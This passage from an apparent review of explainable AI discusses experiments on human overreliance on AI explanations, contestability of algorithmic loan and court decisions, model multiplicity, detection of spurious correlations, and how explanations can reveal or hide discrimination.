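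An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a person is solving a maze with an AI's help. A right answer earns 100 points. The AI is right 80% of the time, and she always succeeds if she solves the maze herself. She can accept the AI's answer, solve the maze herself, or check the AI's explanation and solve the maze only if the explanation is wrong. She also loses points for effort. The table shows the average score for each strategy.

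| Maze and explanation | Cost of solving | Cost of checking | Accept | Solve | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, path drawn in | 5 | 5 | 80 | 95 | 94 | Solve |
| Large maze, path drawn in | 45 | 5 | 80 | 55 | 86 | Check |
| Large maze, list of turns | 45 | 25 | 80 | 55 | 66 | Accept |
| The same, right answer worth 200 | 45 | 25 | 160 | 155 | 166 | Check |

When a maze is small, people solve it themselves whether or not the AI explains its answer, so there is no overreliance to reduce. When the maze is large, they accept the AI's answer if it comes without an explanation, but a drawn path makes checking worth the effort. A list of directions such as "left, up, right" is so hard to follow that they accept the answer without checking it, unless the reward is higher.

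In general, if $B$ is the value of a right answer, $a$ the AI's accuracy, $s$ the cost of solving and $c$ the cost of checking, then checking beats accepting when

$$c < (1 - a)(B - s).$$

In the large maze, the right-hand side is $0.2 \times 55 = 11$ points. If the AI were right 99% of the time, it would fall to about half a point, and even the drawn path would not be worth checking. By this reasoning, as AI systems get more accurate, people will check less and miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Checking less can be a good strategy for the person and still be dangerous where a single error does great harm, because the person's own reward rarely includes the harm to others.

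The experiments used mazes with four possible exits and an AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall. Participants in the pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time on their own. In the first study, 340 participants worked on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Showing them the AI's path reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes but didn't find one, although people who weren't shown the path did rely on the AI more there than in the small mazes.

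Their later studies fit the account better. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow, and paying participants more for right answers also reduced it. Participants also put a higher money value on explanations that were easy to read and on explanations for hard mazes. These results are strong evidence against the idea that people can't help overrelying, but weaker evidence about the explanations people usually get. A wrong answer in these mazes always came with a visible fault, such as a path that crossed a wall, while highlighted words in a film review have no comparable fault to spot.

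It is hard to tell whether people fail to check an AI's suggestions because checking takes too much time and effort or because they aren't engaged. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing itself works by changing how much time and effort people save by relying on the AI. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds for a suggestion, for example, no longer saves much time by accepting it unchecked. Time and effort alone still don't easily explain the meal results, since comparing a short list with a picture looks easy. But people without the AI found the right ingredient only about half the time, so the comparison may have been harder than it looks.

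### Arguments and evidence

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, and they can also cite sources. An experiment by Kim and colleagues, described in a review of research on AI advisers, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), separated the effects of explanations and sources. Explanations made people rate answers more highly, ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on the answers, whether right or wrong. Sources and noticeable inconsistencies in the text reduced reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

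It is less clear that sources help because people read them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) describe a question-answering experiment in which participants overrelied less when answers came with sources, although they opened any of them only 22% to 28% of the time. They suspect that participants judged the sources by reputation. If so, the sources again served as a sign of competence, but this time the sign happened to help. The few participants who clicked may instead account for the whole improvement.

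Irons and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency, compared an argument with evidence more directly. An AI had extracted facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three articles about threatened animals. Participants judged whether each fact was correct, and on average 30% were not. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

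People reached verdicts faster with either the paragraphs or the explanations than with the full article, and they remained confident in those verdicts. Their verdicts were about as accurate with the paragraphs as with the full article, but with the explanations they accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. Preliminary evidence suggested that this overreliance was worse for complex answers, such as a study's main finding.

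Both aids were quick to use, so reading time can't explain the difference. The effort of checking still can, because the paragraphs are the evidence, while a reader who wants to check an explanation also needs the article. Another possibility is that the explanations persuaded people who read them carefully. If so, forcing readers to pay more attention could make matters worse.

The experiment was a hard test for explanations because Irons and colleagues told the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. It sometimes generated arguments against a wrong answer instead, and they kept those texts. The result therefore applies best to a system that generates justifications for its answers, right or wrong. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped people more.

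Warren and colleagues gave 208 online participants eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict and its level of certainty. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Everyone could open the two documents the verdict was based on. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

Participants named the documents as the most useful information whether or not the AI was right, and with or without an explanation. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them if the explanation seemed thin or flawed. This counts against a simple version of the competence account, since participants did judge the content. Those who trusted the AI more used its explanations more and the documents less, but the study can't establish whether trust caused this difference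 or resulted from it.

This may not carry over fully to ordinary use, for two reasons. First, people may call something useful even if it doesn't improve their decisions. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more satisfied with an AI search tool even though their decisions were less accurate. Second, participants in this study could open the documents with one click, on a screen that asked them to evaluate the AI. In an early trial, participants read the documents so closely that they neglected the AI's verdicts and explanations, so the researchers changed the task and added a time limit. Someone in a hurry to book a flight is unlikely to read that closely.

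Each cause suggests a different remedy. If people don't engage, a designer can require them to make their own choice first. If checking takes too much effort, the provider can put the relevant paragraph next to the answer. If people take explanations as a sign that the system is competent, they need better information about how competent it is, and general warnings don't seem to provide it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. The loan officer had this kind of help, since he knew that the model was weak on recent arrivals. Explanations worded to match the model's internal confidence also helped, bringing users' confidence closer to the model's real accuracy.

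### The ruling that fewer people want to appeal

In all these experiments, the person who reads the explanation makes the decision, whereas a person affected by a decision has to judge whether to accept what someone else decided. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes a study of affected people by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

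On a scale from 1 to 7, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The wish to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the general explanation and to 4.33 with the explanation of the recommendation. The researchers attribute most of the effect on trust to people feeling that the process was fair and, above all, to their feeling respected, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the effect.

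The release presents this as good news for courts, and that view has some merit. A court that gives reasons treats the losing party as someone who is owed them, which has value even if it changes nothing else. Appeals are slow and expensive, and people who understand why they lost may avoid a hopeless one. The explanations also didn't produce blind faith. Confidence in the process rose only to about the middle of the scale, and the average wish to appeal stayed above the midpoint even in the groups with explanations.

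But courts also find their mistakes through appeals. The release gives one figure for each group and doesn't separate sound rulings from mistaken ones, so it can't show whether people became better at telling which rulings to challenge. In an invented example, 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of those rulings are wrong, and 60% of these people appeal if they get no explanation. The table shows two ways explanations could reduce the number of appeals.

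| | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 900 sound rulings |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 540 |
| Explanation that reassures everyone equally | 45 | 405 |
| Explanation that helps people spot errors | 80 | 300 |

Both explanations reduce appeals, so both would look successful in a survey of people's average wish to appeal. But the reassuring one leaves 15 more wrong rulings unchallenged. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern with beer reviews, where explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

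The role of respect is a further reason for doubt, because a person can feel respected by an explanation that is false or too general to reveal an error in her own case. Participants could hardly have learned from the explanation of how the AI worked whether the court had misread their evidence, yet it reduced their wish to appeal almost as much as the explanation of the recommendation did. A court or software supplier that wanted fewer appeals would therefore have little reason to offer the more revealing explanation.

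The cases were also imagined, and rating a wish to appeal on a seven-point scale is not the same as appealing. People who could lose a home or custody of a child have far more reason to check, so by the reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues they should be harder to reassure. A better test would plant an error in half of the rulings, such as a wrong date that decides the case, and mention the date in the explanation. If the explanations worked, people with faulty rulings would want to appeal more than before.

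## Reliability: whether an explanation can show that a decision or model is wrong

A person who appeals a bank's decision has to show that something is wrong with it. An explanation might help her do that, or it might help the bank's engineers find out that the whole model is unsafe to use. These are separate problems, because a model can be right about 95% of applicants and still be wrong about her, or get her case right and fail on next year's applicants.

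### Contestability and recourse

The $14,000 in the bank's letter gives the applicant recourse, meaning a change she can make to get a different decision next time. Recourse presupposes that the refusal was correct. Contestability is her ability to show that the refusal was wrong and have it reversed. She would contest it by writing back that she had $14,000 all along, in an account the bank overlooked.

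Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that seeking recourse and challenging a decision require different information. For recourse, an applicant needs to know what she can change. Grounds for a challenge often lie in things she can't change, or in someone else's mistake. The bank loses nothing by telling her how to qualify, but it has little reason to help her challenge its decision.

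### Three standards for one decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define exactly what it means for a decision to be wrong. Let $y$ be 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if she wouldn't. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so the "normatively correct" decision is simply $y$. (The word refers to the bank's own aim, whether or not that aim is morally right.)

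Nobody knows $y$ in advance, so the bank accepts some risk and sets a threshold $\tau$, say a 60% chance of repayment. Let $p(x)$ be the true chance for someone with her features $x$. The "epistemically correct" decision is to approve her if $p(x)$ is above 60%. But the bank doesn't know $p$ either. It has a model's estimate $\hat p$ and a record $\tilde x$ that may contain mistakes, and these produce the actual decision:

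$$d^* = y, \qquad d(x) = \mathbf{1}[p(x) > \tau], \qquad \hat d(\tilde x) = \mathbf{1}[\hat p(\tilde x) > \tau].$$

If the bank approves an applicant whose true chance of repaying is 70%, and she then loses her job and defaults, the approval was epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. The framework has four levels, and only the top two give the bank a reason to reverse its decision.

| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence |
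|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would repay | Facts the bank neglected |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank misjudged someone with her features | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| "Somewhere" contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone similar | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | An estimate for someone similar is off, perhaps without affecting any decision | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

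### An error near her case

Many scholars have expected explanations to help people challenge decisions. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that counterfactuals could help people exercise their right to contest a decision. Selbst and Barocas argued in 2018 that people also need to compare the explanation with their own intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this argument the most detailed account of how a challenge would work, and they test its limits.

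Suppose the applicant asks for $10,000 and the bank refuses, but says it would have approved $10,400. She objects that a larger loan can't be easier to repay. If she is right, the model is wrong about at least one of the two requests. The invented figures below show why this doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong.

| Scenario | Request | True chance of repayment | Model's estimate | Actual decision | Epistemically correct decision |
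|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | 55% | 58% | Refuse | Refuse |
| A | $10,400 | 54% | 61% | Approve | Refuse |
| B | $10,000 | 66% | 58% | Refuse | Approve |
| B | $10,400 | 65% | 61% | Approve | Approve |

In scenario A, the model's mistake is about a request she never made, and the bank was right to refuse the one she did make. In scenario B, the mistake harms her. The bank's letter is the same in both scenarios, so she can't tell from it which one she is in.

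Freiesleben and colleagues found a case like this in the German credit records. A decision tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. They picked the most striking case among the refused applicants, and they had let the tree grow without a limit on its depth. The tree was right 68% of the time on records in which 70% of applicants were good risks, so approving everyone would have been right slightly more often. The case shows that such explanations can occur, but a bank with a reasonable model would produce far fewer of them.

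A LIME explanation supports an even weaker conclusion. LIME might give loan size a positive weight because the model's estimate rises from 40% to 45% as the loan grows. The trend is wrong, but every estimate is below 60%, so every refusal may be right. Her rule of thumb may also be wrong. A lender can treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently for a good legal reason, and a very high income may come from unstable self-employment.

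According to Freiesleben and colleagues, an error somewhere nearby is a very weak signal, because most models make errors somewhere. This seems too dismissive of the $10,400 letter, which narrows the error down to one or both of two nearly identical requests. Huang and Grote distinguish between evidence that is enough to trigger a review and evidence to overturn the decision. The letter should be enough to trigger a review, in which a person could look for the kinds of evidence that justify a reversal.

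### Equally good models that disagree

A bank's model depends partly on chance, for example on which records ended up in the training data. Suppose the bank repeats its training procedure 100 times and gets 100 models of about equal accuracy, of which 65 refuse the applicant and 35 approve her. If the epistemically correct decision is to approve her, 65 of the models are wrong about her. If it is to refuse her, 35 are wrong. So at least 35% are wrong either way. Freiesleben and colleagues state this as a lower bound:

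$$\Pr(\hat d \ne d) \;\ge\; \min\{\Pr(\hat d = 1),\ \Pr(\hat d = 0)\},$$

where the probability is over the random draw of a model. Researchers call such disagreement predictive multiplicity.

The 35% minimum chance of error applies before the bank draws its model, so it isn't the chance that her refusal is wrong. Once the bank has drawn a model that refuses her, whether the refusal is right depends on whether she belongs below the threshold, which can't be determined by counting models. The count does show that the bank has no good reason to prefer a model that refuses her to one that approves her. The bank could reply that it follows the majority, which is a decent answer if the models split 90 to 10 but a poor one if they split 51 to 49. Freiesleben and colleagues don't say how much disagreement should lead to a reversal. Even when all 100 models agree, the decision may be wrong, because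 they may have learned the same mistake from the same records.

The bank also has some control over how much disagreement it finds. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) calls the smaller share the conflict ratio, which is 0.35 in the example. The researchers created artificial data in which half of the cases were impossible to predict, so the true ratio for those cases was 0.5. When they trained 10,000 models on the same records and varied only the settings, they found far too little conflict. They came much closer with 200 models, each trained on a different random sample of the records. A bank could therefore make its decisions look more certain by retraining on identical data. The bank and the applicant could also dispute how accurate a model must be to count. The researchers accepted any model within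 10 percentage points of the best one's accuracy, and a bank could call this too lenient because an approval from a clearly worse model gives the applicant only a weak argument. An applicant could object that a narrower cutoff is too strict.

Models of similar quality disagree more often in some studies than in others. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. From records of about 17,500 releases, they built 78 simple scoring models of similar quality. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Most of the disagreement was about people close to the threshold. The models' weights differed considerably, though, so two models could give a prisoner the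 same risk level for different reasons. Earlier studies with other data often found more disagreement. The 78 models also had to meet fairness requirements and lower a prisoner's risk score for progress in rehabilitation, which may have made them more alike.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They call this a built-in appeal because it automatically gives the prisoner what a successful objection would have achieved. Compared with a single scoring model, the policy reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. Among the 1,881 people in the test, that is roughly 200 fewer people wrongly labelled and 77 more reoffenders missed. Singh and Castillo defend this trade-off for punitive decisions, where the law already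 gives the person the benefit of the doubt. The policy may not suit lending, because a bank would be unlikely to lend to everyone whom one model in 100 approves.

Disagreement between models may also matter less when a person makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested whether such disagreement affects what people decide.

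### Wrong records and neglected facts

Wrong data is the most straightforward ground for reversing a decision. Suppose the bank's record shows a balance of $4,000, but the applicant proves that she had $14,000. If the model approves her with the correct figure, the bank can uphold the refusal only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to be able to see the data behind a decision and run the model on corrected values.

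An explanation reveals a mistake in a person's data only by luck. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its record overstates her debt-to-income ratio. If a counterfactual explanation gives the ratio she would need for approval, she can see that hers is already lower and that the record must be wrong. If it instead gives the savings she would need, she learns nothing about the mistake. Showing her the record and asking whether it is correct is easier and more reliable.

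A decision can also be right based on the record but wrong because the record omits a relevant fact. The applicant may have signed a contract for a job that doubles her salary, but the model has no input for this. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this with a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts and the version history of her essay. The model can't estimate how much the new contract improves the applicant's chance of repaying, so she has to persuade a person.

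They support this with a theorem that if a bank's estimates are perfect, using more facts never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. As stated, this holds only if the bank's threshold for approval is a 50% chance of repayment. Suppose the threshold is 60%, and 100 applicants each have a 62% chance of repaying. The bank approves them all and 38 default. A new fact splits them into 50 people with a 58% chance and 50 with a 66% chance. The bank now refuses the first group, of whom 29 would have repaid, and approves the second, of whom 17 default. That makes 46 wrong decisions instead of 38.

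Considering new facts still helps if we count costs instead of errors. A 60% threshold makes sense for a bank that loses one and a half times as much from a default as from turning away a good customer. With errors weighted this way, considering new facts reduces the cost from 57 to 54.5. A more practical difficulty is that applicants choose which facts to submit, so the bank may hear about their new jobs but not their new debts.

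### Letting applicants question the model

Explanations can still help people find the evidence they need. In another example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. According to a counterfactual explanation, the risk would not be high if he weren't vegan. The model has presumably learned that vegans often lack iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and in his case he has to avoid too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. He can use the explanation to work out which medical fact to bring up, even though it doesn't prove that the prediction is wrong. This example is the best support for the view that explanations enable people to challenge decisions, though Yaojun also has to know a good deal about diet and anaemia.

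A different but equally true counterfactual might have been useless to him, and an organisation that expects a challenge has a reason to choose that one. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting the person affected choose the questions. The applicant could change any input and see the model's decision, but only a limited number of times, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. A case worker who knows the model and earlier disputes would help the applicant choose questions likely to reveal a problem.

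Huang and Grote's proposal closely resembles the access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend for checking data, and the two complement each other. An applicant's questions to the model would show her where to look for a mistake, and her documents would prove it. Huang and Grote concede that case workers are expensive and that some applicants would use the answers to game the model. Neither paper tested its proposal with real applicants, so it is unclear how many would find a mistake within, say, ten questions.

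Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects more broadly that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. This is a fair criticism of LIME, but it doesn't apply to counterfactuals. The model really would approve the $10,400 request, so if that approval is a mistake, it is the model's mistake. Leonelli proposes that a language model instead pass each case to a Bayesian network, a diagram in which experts have recorded how the relevant facts affect each other's probabilities. An affected person could then dispute a particular link in the diagram. But Leonelli acknowledges that translating ordinary text into the network's variables is an unsolved problem, and a mistranslation would distort the person's case before it reached the network.

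### Whether the model will work on new cases

An engineer deciding whether to use a model needs to know how it will perform on people who aren't in its training data. The usual evidence is its accuracy on records kept out of training. But as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains, those records often contain the same misleading patterns as the training data, so a model that relies on those patterns still scores well.

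A readable model can expose such a pattern. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a program that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The records were accurate, but asthma patients had done better because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive. More test records from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the danger, because asthma patients did well in those too. The researchers noticed it because the program's rules were readable. They rejected a more accurate neural network trained on the same records because they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

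Someone still had to recognise that the rule was dangerous. The data scientists in the census experiment had readable charts too, and on average they missed more than half of the planted problems.

Post-hoc explanations have also exposed faulty models, as when LIME's word list showed that the atheism classifier relied on "Posting" and "Host". These are spurious cues, inputs that predict the answer in the data without any real connection to it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would reveal a cue that the user doesn't already suspect. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to other images made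 it switch to that class more than 85% of the time. A sound model switched less than 10% of the time.

Heat maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output, highlighted the tag when a defective model was given an image that contained it. They were much worse at revealing the blur. They also highlighted the tag for sound models that ignored it, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted couldn't be sure that the model was defective.

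The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. The table shows their median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants had been warned about possible spurious cues.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
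| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influence of named concepts, such as the cue | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

As Adebayo and colleagues conclude, no explanation led participants without a warning to reject the defective model. The heat maps and the concept scores lowered the median from 4 to 3, though, so they seem to have raised some doubt. Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores turned against the model.

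Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about hidden cues than people can see. They trained 100 defective and 100 sound models on simple pictures of shapes, then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model it came from. On new models, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. But it had learned from 140 models already labelled as defective or sound for that particular cue, and an engineer with one model and no idea what might be wrong with it would have no such examples.

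Later researchers have tried to do without that prior knowledge, for example by comparing many explanations and looking for what recurs. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) groups the sounds that explanations repeatedly highlight so that a person can inspect them. This revealed, for instance, that a model was using laughter to predict applause. However, a recurring highlight doesn't prove that a model has learned a shortcut from its training data. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), explanations reliably located a cough that researchers had planted in recordings of emotional speech, but in one example the explanation also gave the cough some weight for a model trained without the planted coughs. The researchers thought that this model might really be reacting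 to the unfamiliar sound.

A more direct way to find out is to remove the suspected cue and see whether the output changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples and proposes cues, each written as a small program that checks a text for it. Statistical tests select the cues that are associated with a particular label. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove a cue without changing their meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's confidence in that label falls.

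The last step matters because a cue in the data may have no effect on the model. Ravuru and Srivastava used a data set of sentence pairs in which pairs containing the word "never" are often labelled "contradiction". The edits confirmed that BERT, an older language model, used nine of ten cues, while RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same pairs, used six. In a test on film reviews, the method found no cues that the models relied on.

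The method can find only cues that the language model suggests and can express as a simple test. For models in general, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious cues as a significant challenge. Confirming that a model uses an input also does not show whether it should. An edit test on the pneumonia model would have shown that it relied on asthma, but seeing why that was dangerous required knowing how hospitals treat asthma patients.

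## Fairness: what explanations reveal and conceal about discrimination

A bank's model can go wrong by relying on an applicant's postcode as badly as the hospital's model did by relying on asthma. The postcode may predict repayment well in the bank's records but also indicate ethnicity, because ethnic groups often live in different places. A refusal letter that cites the postcode can be true and clear without mentioning ethnicity, even if the bank refuses one ethnic group far more often than another.

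### Three kinds of fairness

Group fairness compares a model's decisions about whole groups, such as men and women. Its simplest form, statistical parity, requires the bank to approve both groups at the same rate. If $D = 1$ means approval and $G$ is the applicant's group, then

$$P(D = 1 \mid G = 1) = P(D = 1 \mid G = 2).$$

Equal opportunity requires equal rates only among people who would repay, so that a creditworthy applicant has the same chance in either group. Equalised odds adds the same requirement for people who would default. A bank usually can't meet every such requirement at once. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, repeat a well-known result that statistical parity, equalised odds and calibration can't all hold when groups repay at different rates. (A model is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 60% chance of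 repaying, 60% do repay, whichever group they belong to.)

Individual fairness requires the bank to treat similar people alike. For any two applicants $x$ and $x'$,

$$d_Y\bigl(f(x), f(x')\bigr) \le L \, d_X(x, x'),$$

where $d_X$ measures how different the applicants are, $d_Y$ measures how different their results are, and $L$ is a constant. Somebody has to choose $d_X$, and a lot depends on the choice. Two applicants who differ only in their postcodes count as identical if $d_X$ ignores postcodes.

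Procedural fairness concerns how the bank reaches its decisions. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, complain that researchers often reduce it to whether a model uses a sensitive feature such as gender or ethnicity. They point to Leventhal's broader list of criteria from 1980: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias, and the possibility of correcting mistakes.

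| Kind of fairness | Question about the bank | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Does it approve both groups equally often, or make equally many mistakes about them? | Decisions and group membership for many applicants and, for mistakes, who would have repaid |
| Individual | Does it treat similar applicants alike? | Decisions about pairs of applicants, and an agreed measure of similarity |
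| Procedure | Does it apply acceptable criteria consistently and correct its errors? | How the model uses its inputs, and how the bank handles complaints |

One applicant's explanation bears mainly on procedure. It contains no information about how often the bank approves other people.

### A true reason and an unequal result

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups apply for a loan. In group one, 80% live in postcode A and 20% in postcode B. In group two, the proportions are reversed. The bank's model approves 70% of applicants from A and 30% of those from B, whatever their group.

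| | Live in A | Approved in A | Live in B | Approved in B | Approved in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 800 | 560 | 200 | 60 | 620 |
| Group two | 200 | 140 | 800 | 240 | 380 |

The bank approves 62% of applicants in group one and 38% in group two, although its model doesn't use ethnicity as an input. Every letter correctly gives the applicant's postcode as a reason for the decision. Two people from B with the same finances get the same letter even if they belong to different groups, so an applicant who compares hers with a neighbour's will find nothing wrong.

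The gap of 24 percentage points is the product of two differences:

$$(0.8 - 0.2) \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 0.24.$$

Explanations of the model can reveal the second difference, the effect of living in A instead of B. The first difference is a fact about where people live, so studying the model cannot reveal it.

Computer scientists call this redundant encoding because other inputs duplicate the information in the sensitive one. Deck and colleagues found articles that treated a low weight on a sensitive feature as a guarantee of statistical parity. They argue that a low weight is neither necessary nor sufficient for parity, and that LIME and SHAP don't account for correlations between inputs such as ethnicity and postcode.

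The gap doesn't show whether the bank is unfair, either. Suppose the people it approves are exactly those who would repay. Then every creditworthy applicant in both groups gets a loan, and equal opportunity holds even though statistical parity fails. Suppose instead that half of each group would repay, and that within each postcode the model's approvals are unrelated to who would repay. Then a creditworthy applicant has a 62% chance of approval in group one and a 38% chance in group two. The letters and approval rates are the same in both cases. An auditor can't tell them apart without knowing who would have repaid, and the bank never finds that out about the people it refuses.

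It is also wrong to infer that a model is unfair because it uses ethnicity. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests used to predict success at college. Some students can afford training and can retake the test, so the same score may mean different things in different groups. A student who scores 600 on her only attempt, without a tutor, may well be more able than someone who reached 600 on a third attempt after months of tutoring. A model can partly allow for this if it has data on which group each student belongs to. Without that data, it will underrate students like her. This doesn't settle whether the law permits such an adjustment.

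### Seven claims about fairness

Deck and colleagues surveyed 175 articles on explainable AI and fairness and sorted the claimed benefits into seven types. The table pairs each type with one of the survey's main objections.

| Claimed benefit of explanations | Objection |
|---|---|
| They make AI fair, in some unspecified sense | Definitions of fairness conflict, and a completely open model can still be unfair |
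| They let people report unfairness | A low weight on ethnicity doesn't mean equal results |
| They let people find its source | The answer depends on the definition of fairness they started with |
| They let people remove it | Suppressing ethnicity leaves the inputs that stand in for it, and can increase errors about a minority |
| They inform people's judgement of fairness | Providers can select or distort what people see |
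| They make people feel fairly treated | People can feel fairly treated when they aren't |
| They let people apply their own idea of fairness | Common explanations don't contain the information people would need |

The survey's main search ended in September 2022, so it largely predates explanations written by modern language models. It also analyzes what researchers claimed and doesn't measure how often explanations help. Measuring that requires experiments on people who use them.

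### What people conclude from explanations

*Explaining Models* (Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested four styles of explanation on more than 160 online workers, who judged the fairness of a model that predicted reoffending. Their judgements depended on the style and on their existing views about fairness. Some styles seemed better at exposing a problem with the whole model, and others at exposing unequal treatment in a particular case. An organisation could therefore make its model seem fairer by changing only the explanation.

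Other experiments in the survey by Deck and colleagues had similar results. In one from 2022, people judged a decision's fairness mostly by whether it was favourable. In another from the same year, explanations raised ratings of fairness even when the researchers had presented the model as unfair. Deck and colleagues therefore want explanations to lead people to see a system as fair if and only if it is.

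But a person who correctly suspects a model of bias may still not know which of its outputs to reject. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this with 600 online participants. Each participant read 14 short biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher, with a recommendation from an AI. The study used biographies chosen so that the AI's mistakes followed gender stereotypes. The AI mistook three of the four female professors for teachers and three of the four male teachers for professors, and it was right about everyone else.

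The researchers had trained two models that gave identical recommendations for these 14 people. One used words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife". A third of the participants saw the first model's words highlighted, a third saw the second model's, and a third saw no explanation. The researchers used simple weighted sums for both models so that the explanations would be faithful.

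| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Gap between women and men in how often participants called a professor a teacher | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |
| Rating of the AI's fairness (1 to 5) | (not asked) | 3.53 | 2.54 |

The differences in accuracy were too small to be significant. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, reports that participants who saw gendered words rejected recommendations at a rate 4.5 percentage points higher than those who saw job-related words. But they rejected correct recommendations along with wrong ones, so they got no better at telling the two apart. Similarly, participants who thought the AI least fair rejected 52% of its recommendations and those who thought it fairest rejected 31%, but the proportion of justified rejections was about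 the same.

The gender gap halved because participants went against the stereotype, classifying more women as professors and more men as teachers. All the AI's mistakes in this test followed the stereotype, so going against it was bound to correct some of them. If the AI had tended to mistake male professors for teachers, the same habit could have widened the gap. The experiment is good evidence that explanations can change who suffers from mistakes without reducing their number, but it doesn't show that highlighting gendered words makes decisions fairer in general.

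Much like someone who reads the postcode letters, the participants who saw job-related words were given an unobjectionable reason for each recommendation. They rated the AI as fairer and ended up with a wider gender gap than people who saw no explanation. Yet the recommendations were the same ones that looked unfair when the gendered words were highlighted. Even in that version, the clues weren't always obvious, because the gendered words included "dance", "art" and "engineering", which are strongly associated with gender but don't mention it.

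### Neutral principles from a language model

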